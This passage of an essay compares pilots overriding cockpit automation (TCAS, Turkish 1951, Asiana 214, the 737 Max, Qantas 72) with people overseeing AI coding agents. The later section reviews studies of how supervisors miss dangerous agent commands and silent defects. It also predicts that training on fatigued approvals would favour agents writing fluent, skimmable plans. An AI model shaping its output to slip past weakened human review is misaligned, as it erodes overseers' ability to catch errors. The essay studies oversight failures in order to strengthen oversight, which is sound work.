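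Another aircraft's height and path are hard to judge by eye in a few seconds, though pilots may trust their eyes more than a calculation. They may also be looking at the wrong aircraft. In one case, the pilot of a regional jet on approach saw an ultralight and judged that it was higher than the jet. TCAS told the jet to climb, but the pilot descended to pass underneath. The ultralight was in fact 200 feet below, and the two aircraft passed 200 feet apart vertically and less than a tenth of a nautical mile apart horizontally.

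An RA can also look wrong to a pilot who understands the display correctly. The crew of a Boeing 777 did not follow an RA to descend when a business jet was climbing below them, because they thought that descending towards it would be dangerous. The two aircraft came within half a nautical mile of each other, separated vertically by 100 to 200 feet. Passing beneath a fast-climbing aircraft can be safer, because it may soon be higher. The survey suggests that only about 30 per cent of pilots had practised this kind of crossing manoeuvre in training.

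These pilots had a reason to doubt TCAS, but their evidence was worse than the computer's data. A crew that had abandoned a landing had a better reason. An Airbus was climbing towards them from the runway, and they received a TCAS instruction to descend. The pilot thought descending would bring the aircraft too close to the ground and instead turned away, keeping the Airbus in sight. Below about 1,100 feet above the ground, TCAS does not issue instructions to descend, but it does not otherwise account for every hill. The two aircraft still passed only 260 feet apart in height, so the pilot's decision had a drawback even if it was right.

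Visual contact probably does not explain most of the weak responses in the radar study. Nearly half of the RAs that surveyed pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance with climb and descend RAs was also poor at high altitude. Deliberate disobedience may be most common near airports, while slow or hesitant responses happen everywhere.

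Omission bias could contribute to this hesitation, because most aircraft do not respond to an RA until the pilot acts. Of the 139 pilots who described a departure from an RA, 64 had not manoeuvred at all and 49 had manoeuvred less than TCAS required. But surprise, lack of practice and reluctance to disturb passengers with a sudden movement could produce the same pattern.

### Letting the autopilot respond

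If the problem is that pilots respond late or weakly, the aircraft could respond for them. Airbus offers an autopilot that follows RAs automatically. It starts the manoeuvre without delay and aims for 200 feet per minute more than TCAS requires, so the pilots can easily see that it is working. If the autopilot is off, the same system shows the pilots how to fly the manoeuvre by hand. By 2017 it was available on every Airbus type except the A340.

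This autopilot carries out the manoeuvre unless the pilots stop it. This should reduce missed responses, but the pilots still have to notice if the manoeuvre is unsafe. They have only seconds to do so, and may never have seen the system make a mistake.

EUROCONTROL rated automatic flying by far the most effective of the measures it considered, with a score of 78 per cent. The score came from experts' analysis of which situations automatic flying could help with, not from measured results. Pritchett and Fleming's experimental evidence is mixed. Automatic flying increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance during crossing climbs, in which one aircraft must climb through the other's height. Pilots may need automation most in these counterintuitive manoeuvres, so a system that performs badly in them could create a new danger while solving a more common problem.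 Training also improved compliance in the experiment, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

The radar data show no clear benefit from the automatic system either. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not separate Airbus aircraft that had the system from those that lacked it, so the comparison is not a fair test.

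Airbus also has a system that prevents some RAs. When an aircraft approaching its assigned height receives a traffic advisory, the autopilot reduces its vertical speed. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* argues that the two functions together can improve safety. The case for preventing RAs is strong, because so many come from aircraft levelling off normally. Pilots would have fewer unnecessary instructions to follow and fewer chances to follow one incorrectly.

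### ACAS X

Since 2008, the FAA has funded work on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. TCAS uses fixed rules to decide when to issue an RA and which one to issue. For ACAS X, engineers instead build a statistical model of how aircraft might move over the next few seconds. They assign penalties to bad outcomes, including loss of safe separation, unnecessary alerts and reversals. A computer then uses dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action at each earlier moment, and stores the results in a large table.

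In flight, ACAS X estimates the probable positions and speeds of nearby aircraft about once a second. It then looks in the table for the best action, which may be to do nothing. The main version, ACAS Xa, would replace TCAS on airliners. Other versions would serve closely spaced parallel runways, small private aircraft and drones. The drone version could also order turns.

In 2017, EUROCONTROL expected ACAS X to improve safety and reduce unnecessary alerts, and thought it might be available by 2020. Experience with early ground proximity warnings suggests that fewer unnecessary alerts could make pilots take the remaining ones more seriously, though this is only a prediction about their behaviour. Few pilots in the survey said they departed from an RA because they distrusted TCAS, and a better calculation will not help much if pilots believe they can see the other aircraft and judge its path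 for themselves.

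## When should pilots take over from flight automation?

A pilot who overrides TCAS usually adds to the danger, but in other emergencies the automation causes the danger and the pilot has to override it. Crews failed to do this in time in five accidents between 2008 and 2019. Some did not notice the fault or misunderstood it, one noticed it but delayed, and others tried to counteract the automation but could not stop it soon enough.

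### A false height at Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the aircraft's left radio altimeter, one of two that measure height above the ground. It read −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that reading and switched to a mode meant for the last moments of a landing, cutting the engines to idle. The autopilot used the working right altimeter and kept following the path to the runway, raising the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed.

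A controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, which left it above the normal path. The crew therefore needed idle power to descend and slow down at the same time. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, found that the automation did what the crew expected for 70 seconds. The cockpit display showed "RETARD", but the same word appears during an ordinary descent.

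The pilots knew about the fault in the left altimeter. A false landing-gear warning sounded 11 minutes before the crash, and the captain mentioned the altimeter soon afterwards. A third pilot, on board because the first officer was still in training, mentioned it again less than 90 seconds before the crash, and the captain replied "Okay". They were using the right-hand autopilot, and Boeing's manuals and training did not tell pilots that the autothrottle still took its height from the left altimeter. Dekker thinks they believed they had isolated the fault.

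The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. For the next 24 seconds the crew worked through the landing checklist, and nobody reacted to the airspeed display, even when its frame began to flash at 126 knots. The captain was telling the first officer to take the items one by one, which suggests that the captain had not noticed the falling speed, rather than noticed it and chosen not to intervene.

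At 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew did not apply full power until nine seconds after the warning. In simulator tests, pilots could wait about five seconds after the warning and still recover with normal techniques. They could wait up to nine only if they disconnected the autopilot immediately and kept the nose from rising too far.

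The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around) if they had not finished their preparations by 1,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board wants pilots to follow such rules strictly. Dekker replies that crews judge an approach by whether it still looks possible, and this one still did. He also argues that the crew had to notice something not happening, as the speed kept falling when it should have levelled off. Even if pilots were told to distrust the automation and watch it more closely, one faulty sensor could still cause the same accident.

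Dekker's explanation of why the crew missed the problem is persuasive, but it also strengthens the case for the 1,000-foot rule. The crew could have followed the rule without understanding the altimeter, because they only had to know that the checklist was unfinished.

The Board's treatment of Boeing is more controversial. DutchNews' *Dutch investigators ‘played down’ design flaws after 2009 Boeing crash* (2020) describes a New York Times investigation that found the Board had played down design flaws under pressure from Boeing and US officials. The Board's published report does criticise Boeing for not warning pilots about the effect of a faulty altimeter on the autothrottle.

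### A late go-around at San Francisco

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The pilot flying was training to be a captain, supervised by an instructor.

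The aircraft was too high, so the pilot chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. The altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) quotes the investigators' finding that this put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The NTSB's slides on the accident, *Operational Factors*, add that the pilot flying had not announced the earlier change of autopilot mode, made just before the instructor set the flaps.

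This pilot had therefore already overridden part of the automation. The crew had taken over the descent while relying on the autothrottle to maintain speed, but taking over had stopped the autothrottle from doing so.

The crew had several cues to intervene. Pooley (2014), in *The ‘automation problem’*, reports that at 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, instead of the normal 700 or so, and the engines were at idle. The airline's rules required a go-around. By 219 feet, the lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are on the right path had all turned red, meaning the aircraft was much too low. The crew began a go-around at 90 feet. At 1,200 feet per minute, descending from 500 feet to 90 takes about 20 seconds.

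Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* puts the spoken call for a go-around only 1.5 seconds before impact. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that by then the aircraft was flying too slowly to climb away.

The NTSB blamed the crew for monitoring the airspeed poorly and for delaying the go-around after they knew the aircraft was too low and too slow. So failure to notice explains only part of the accident. The pilots may have delayed because they were reluctant to intervene, or because they needed those seconds to work out what they were seeing.

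Pooley mainly blames training. He thinks the pilot flying lacked the confidence to fly without the automation and did not understand it well enough to use it. Sheridan also recommends training but asks whether some systems have more modes than a busy pilot can keep track of. The accident supports both explanations, since either better knowledge of the HOLD mode or an autothrottle without that mode might have prevented it.

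### Fighting the software on the 737 Max

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 Max 8s with new software, MCAS, meant to help prevent stalls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that pilots could override MCAS but that Boeing had not explained it to them well.

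On both flights, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly adjusted the tail to push it down. The crews could hardly miss that something was wrong, because the controls were heavy, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. But these signs did not identify the cause, and they divided the pilots' attention.

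The Lion Air flight lasted about 12 minutes. The captain countered MCAS about 20 times with switches on the control column, but each correction stopped it only temporarily. Two other switches would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but the crew did not use them. Their manual did not mention MCAS, and although they noticed the problem and tried to correct it, they did not understand its cause.

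After that crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines how to cut the power, but knowing about the override was not enough to save the Ethiopian crew. They cut the power, then could not move the tail back with the hand-operated wheel because the aircraft was flying too fast. When they turned the power on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

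Kahn and colleagues cite an NTSB review of the two crashes and a related flight that landed safely. The pilots' responses differed, and none matched what Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard. A manufacturer that counts on pilots to correct a failure needs to test whether ordinary crews can do so while all the resulting alarms sound at once.

### Two seconds on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three units for measuring speed, altitude and angle began sending false data. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded by pitching the nose down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

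The captain pulled back on the sidestick, which at first seemed to have no effect. FlightGlobal reports that the computers commanded the first pitch-down for less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The pilots' forum thread *QANTAS Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008* quotes the ATSB as finding that the captain's responses were prompt and "of the appropriate magnitude", and that the aircraft lost only 690 feet in the first pitch-down.

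This crew noticed the problem and acted at once. No pilot could have intervened quickly enough to prevent the injuries, but fastened seat belts would have prevented many of them, and at least 60 seated passengers had theirs undone. The crew landed safely partly because the aircraft had plenty of height to lose, unlike the one at Amsterdam.

### The crews that did take over

Accident files leave out most successful interventions, but the Dutch Safety Board's report also describes six flights on which the same autothrottle fault occurred and the crew landed safely.

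Two of them involved the same aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam. At London Heathrow, two days before the crash, the pilots switched off the autothrottle after four seconds. At Damascus the next day, the autothrottle stayed in landing mode for 94 seconds. As at Amsterdam, the aircraft had been flying too fast, so idle power made sense at first. By the time the crew intervened, the aircraft was 16 knots too slow but still at about 1,400 feet. They then switched the autothrottle back on, the fault returned, and they switched it off again two seconds later. The crew were able to recover even though they had evidently not understood the problem.

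The other four flights took place between April and September 2009. All four crews took control of the thrust levers within ten seconds, before the speed had fallen more than four knots below the target. At Calgary, the first officer had a hand on the levers and felt them move.

Six of these seven crews intervened in time, but we can't infer from this how often pilots catch the fault. Boeing had told airlines about the Amsterdam accident by March 2009, so the last four crews may have known what to look for. The Board also knew only about flights that somebody reported or that investigators found in recorded data. Flight data from several airlines contained several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported, so pilots may have intervened successfully on many more flights.

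Pooley gives two examples of good crews handling problems their procedures did not cover. After an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart in 2010, the pilots stopped following the computer's instructions and relied on their own knowledge of the aircraft. The same year, a Cathay Pacific crew landed an A330 in Hong Kong after contaminated fuel affected both engines. These examples do not show how often crews succeed in such situations.

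A successful intervention can also hide a fault. The Heathrow and Damascus crews did not report the problem because it did not recur on the return flights and could not be reproduced on the ground. None of the 550 safety reports that Turkish Airlines pilots filed in 2008 mentioned the altimeters or an autothrottle that cut power during an approach. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two similar incidents and decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene.

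Something similar happened the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew on the same aircraft stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor and flew on to their destination. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew took off without knowing that this had worked.

### Should an aircraft let pilots exceed its limits?

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Kahn and colleagues contrast two ways of protecting it. Airbus uses hard limits, which stop pilots from leaving the envelope however they move the controls. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots and resist their inputs but let them leave the envelope if they persist.

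The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot may pull too hard. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back to avoid a mountain, and the computer will command the steepest climb that does not stall the aircraft. Without it, the pilot has to find the limit by feel, and may pull too hard and stall, or not hard enough and hit the ground.

Soft limits allow for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. A pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably accept structural damage to gain a few more feet. Soft limits also matter when the computer miscalculates the limit. The computers on Qantas 72 responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall when it was flying normally. But the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this design flaw had made an aircraft pitch down, and Airbus later corrected it. A critic who wants to remove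 the protection would need to show that it causes more accidents than it prevents, and one such event in 28 million hours is weak evidence of that.

Hard limits can also disappear when pilots most need them. In 2009, ice caused the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, to give inconsistent readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers no longer had the data they needed to prevent a stall. Pooley explains that the pilots only had to keep the same engine power and nose angle until the readings returned, which took about a minute at most. Instead, one of them climbed until the aircraft stalled. Some critics argued that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation. That fits Bainbridge's account of how skills fade, although one crash cannot prove it.

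MCAS, a Boeing system, does not fit this contrast neatly. Pilots could switch it off, so in principle they had the final say. But for a crew who did not know how, a system that kept pushing the nose down was at least as restrictive as a hard limit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that MCAS may have broken Boeing's own principle of designing around what pilots have learned from training and experience.

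Kahn and colleagues think neither approach is better in itself, since both manufacturers have very good safety records. They argue that a company should apply its approach consistently and tell pilots clearly about any exception. Their advice is reasonable, but it would not have helped on Qantas 72, where the problem was false data rather than a misunderstanding.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

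The US military has gone further with some fighter jets, whose Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or become distracted or disoriented while flying fast at low level.

Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs, then returns control once the aircraft is safe. It waits until almost the last moment to act because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A conscious pilot can override it.

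Sheridan asks how long automation should wait before taking control. Auto-GCAS waits until an attentive pilot would almost certainly have pulled up. If the pilot hasn't responded by then, that is good evidence that something is wrong with them. Treating inaction as consent is therefore safer here than in a control room, where a supervisor who does nothing may be thinking.

The F-16 fleet began using the system in 2014, and the military started adding it to the F-35 in 2019. By then it had saved at least seven F-16s. The evidence is strongest when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, because there is little doubt the aircraft would have crashed, and weaker when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The count also leaves out any unnecessary climbs, although these do little harm if the pilot can override them or descend again.

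### Four factors for deciding who should have control

There are good reasons for Auto-GCAS and TCAS to take priority over a pilot's judgement, but there were none for the automation at Amsterdam or on the 737 Max. Four factors help explain the difference: who has the better information, how much time remains, whether a mistaken takeover is reversible, and whether other people depend on a predictable response. In the table, a takeover means that the pilots override the automation, except in the case of Auto-GCAS, which takes over from the pilot.

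| Situation | Better information | Time to act | Is a mistaken takeover reversible? | Do others depend on the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS resolution advisory | Usually the computer | About 35 seconds | Rarely, with so little time left | Yes, the other crew |
| Turkish 1951 | Pilots, from the airspeed display | 24 seconds before the stall warning, about 5 after | Yes, they can try the landing again | Very little |
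| Asiana 214 | Pilots, from the displays and the view of the runway | About 20 seconds from 500 feet | Yes, they can try the landing again | Very little |
| 737 Max crashes | Pilots, though they did not know the cause | Minutes | Yes, they can turn the system back on | No |
| Qantas 72 | Pilots | Under 2 seconds | Yes, with 37,000 feet of height | No |
| Auto-GCAS | The computer, if the pilot is unconscious or disoriented | Very few seconds | Yes, the pilot can descend again | Rarely |

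The quality of the automation's information matters most in deciding when pilots should take over. A lack of time is a reason to let the automation act alone only if its data are sound. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers acted on faulty data, and their speed made things worse because they injured people before the captain could respond.

Pilots can justifiably act on much weaker suspicions when a takeover is reversible. Suppose an unnecessary go-around does 1 unit of harm, in fuel and delay, and failing to make a necessary one does 1,000. By the threshold formula for overriding a machine that may be wrong, the crew should go around if the chance that they need to is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. They can then look for the fault at a safe height. This is a strong argument for fixed rules such as the one at 1,000 feet, because pilots following them don't have to estimate such a small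 probability.

This reasoning does not apply to TCAS, because the other aircraft's crew depends on a predictable response. An unnecessary go-around, by contrast, surprises nobody, because controllers expect go-arounds and plan for them.

During a flight, the better information can shift between the pilots and the computers without either detecting the change. Automation can guard against this by comparing independent sensors before it acts. Some newer 737s had software that blocked the autothrottle's landing mode if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed at Amsterdam, could not use it, and the Dutch Safety Board found that even the newer software did not always work. Automation also needs a safe way to stop when sensors disagree. On Air France 447, it handed control to two startled pilots when the safest course was to keep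 flying exactly as before.

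## How do people intervene when they supervise AI systems?

Agents are the AI systems most like an autopilot. These programs carry out long tasks largely by themselves, for example by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Programmers were the first to use them widely. A programmer can make an agent wait for approval before each action, which is level-five automation, or let it run and interrupt it if something looks wrong. The second option is like level six, except that the agent acts without a countdown.

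### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to these agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers build agents for tasks that nobody has specified step by step, so no one can test everything an agent might do, and someone has to watch it while it works. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and code faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. Users stop reading the requests closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at judging what the agent does.

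Developers often train AI models on users' reactions, so poor supervision can change the system being supervised, an effect that Bainbridge's paper does not describe. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour agents that produce fluent, skimmable plans, even if no developer intends this. An autopilot does not change in response to pilots who fail to check it.

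One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Another objection is that agents could explain themselves better. Mitchell and colleagues agree that this would help, but a user who has stopped reading permission requests may not read explanations either.

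The evidence for the argument is uneven. Approval fatigue is well supported, but the claim that agents erode their users' skills relies partly on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on programmers' accounts of how dull it is to check an agent's work. The feedback loop through training is a prediction.

### Approvals and interruptions

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. So they are willing to refuse, but seem to reserve their attention for decisions that determine how the work is done.

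A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

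This decline resembles the loss of vigilance in the older experiments on complacency, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing an automatic check to replace these requests. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers refused, so adding the testers' judgement would have raised the total to 943. A person might contribute more when the danger depends on information the software cannot access.

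Inattention, perhaps combined with a wish to get on with the task, is a better explanation than omission bias for why the testers let the commands through. Omission bias cannot explain it because a permission request stops the agent until the user responds, so a tester who did nothing would have blocked the command.

Users rely less on permission requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every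 step in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but some of the increase would happen even if experienced users watched no more closely than new users. A user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while a user who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt the agent. The experienced group also excludes people who tried the agent and gave up.

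Users often interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic used its own AI model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In about 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, so it did some of the stopping that a supervisor would otherwise have to do.

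Correcting an agent is a normal part of using one. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that the most common type of user kept the same goal throughout and meticulously corrected the agent's work. Some users may have stepped in too soon. Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, a common problem was that the user ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. As with other overrides, it is impossible to know how many of these interventions were mistakes.

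### Accepting finished work

Someone who does not check an agent's individual steps can still inspect the result. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews, made over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Comments on specific parts of the code fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

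Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but the agents may also have improved. The fall in comments fits both explanations, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which is some evidence against the agents having improved. But reviewers gained experience as time passed, so the two are hard to separate, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality.

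In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, even though the researchers had told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

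The seven participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results only partly support Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Skill at the underlying work does seem to matter, as they argue, but people who used agents more were not noticeably worse at overseeing them. With only 36 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

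A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people, but the pattern fits the attentional account of complacency.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. The misses are evidence of inattention and too much trust in a passed check, not of reluctance to intervene.

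### Leaving a visible error alone

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how teachers respond to a mark that is visibly wrong. They preregistered the experiment by publicly recording their plan in advance. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, while others saw one with a single correct answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system and asked the teachers for their own mark.

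| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap from fair mark, colleague label | Average gap from fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI stayed further from the fair mark. The averages in the table differ by 0.2 points, or 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of 0.3 points. A combined analysis provides better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

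Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to how competent the AI seemed, and partly to how responsible it seemed for its decisions. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated these qualities only after they had given their mark. They also rated the AI as less competent than the colleague in both situations, so perceived competence does not easily explain why they would defer to the AI more.

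This experiment comes closer to testing reluctance to intervene than the studies of coding agents, because the teachers had the evidence they needed. But it does not show omission bias. Every teacher had to enter a mark, so keeping the 5 was as much an action as changing it. The exercise was also only a scenario, so the teachers did not risk blame for contradicting the AI.

The larger gaps for lenient marks may be a better sign of moral reluctance. The teachers corrected less of the error when a mark was too lenient, whoever had supposedly given it, and lowering a mark from 5 to 2 harms the student, unlike raising it from 5 to 8. But they may simply have thought that 2 was too low for an honest attempt.

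### Army cadets and AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

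In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of decisions, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to how often civilians changed theirs.

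Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took part three years before the cadets, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. The civilians also had more reason to take advice, because they got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not separate the effect of military education from that of the later date.

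According to the paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of decisions. This probably overstates their distrust. Each civilian had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 decisions with AI advice in those rounds (702 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis contains 1,592, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed with them would count as rejecting correct advice.

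The experiment is useful evidence about trust in advice, but it did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, or whether they would stop a system that was already acting.

### Responsibility for a drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured how responsible overseers feel. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the participant saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system left all six actions available. For others, it left only four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

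Participants with only one available action made better decisions than the others, because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine rounds, but they also felt less morally responsible for a crash. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve decisions or change how responsible participants felt.

People rarely rejected every action. They did so in 50 of 2,800 decisions when the figures for the four groups are added up, although the paper's discussion gives the total as 44. The one-option group rejected every action most often, in 22 of 700 decisions, compared with 28 of 2,100 for the other groups combined. It should have done so least often if feeling less responsible made people accept whatever the machine offered. But rejecting everything could not save the drone, so this is weak evidence about supervisors who have a useful way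 to intervene. The participants were also unlikely to be experienced drone operators, and no real drone could crash.

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that researchers have paid far less attention to moral deliberation and responsibility in human oversight than to its technical and organisational sides. None of these studies tested people in the situation where omission bias should matter most, when they can see that a running AI system is wrong, must act to stop it, and expect blame if they are mistaken.

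### Differences from a control room

Unlike air traffic controllers, people need no licence or emergency training to supervise a coding agent. Controllers also have an exact definition of a loss of separation, whereas a coding agent's user may never have written down what counts as a failure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight as improvised, changing practices that start with how they configure the agent and plan the task. The EU AI Act requires competent overseers only for high-risk systems, which most programming tools are not.

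People who supervise AI agents usually have more time to intervene than pilots do, because an agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can safely stop. They can also undo most of what it does. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its platform are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A needless interruption may therefore waste only a few minutes, so users can reasonably intervene on a weak suspicion. But at that average rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones, and a user who checks only the finished work would discover them too late to prevent them.

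Controllers are paid to watch, whereas people often use an agent so that they can do something else. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet 13 listed subtle bugs that pass review among their main worries. These check-ins have the same weakness as management by exception, because an agent is unlikely to stop and ask about a bug it has not detected.

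Fear of blame is also less likely to hold back a programmer than a controller or a doctor. A radiologist who contradicts a correct AI may look worse to a jury, but a programmer who needlessly stops an agent can usually restart it without explaining why to anyone. Programmers may instead find it harder to tell when to intervene. The controllers in trials of AI advice could compare each suggestion with how they would have solved the conflict, but a programmer who has handed over a whole task may have no solution to compare with the agent's.

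## What makes timely intervention more likely?

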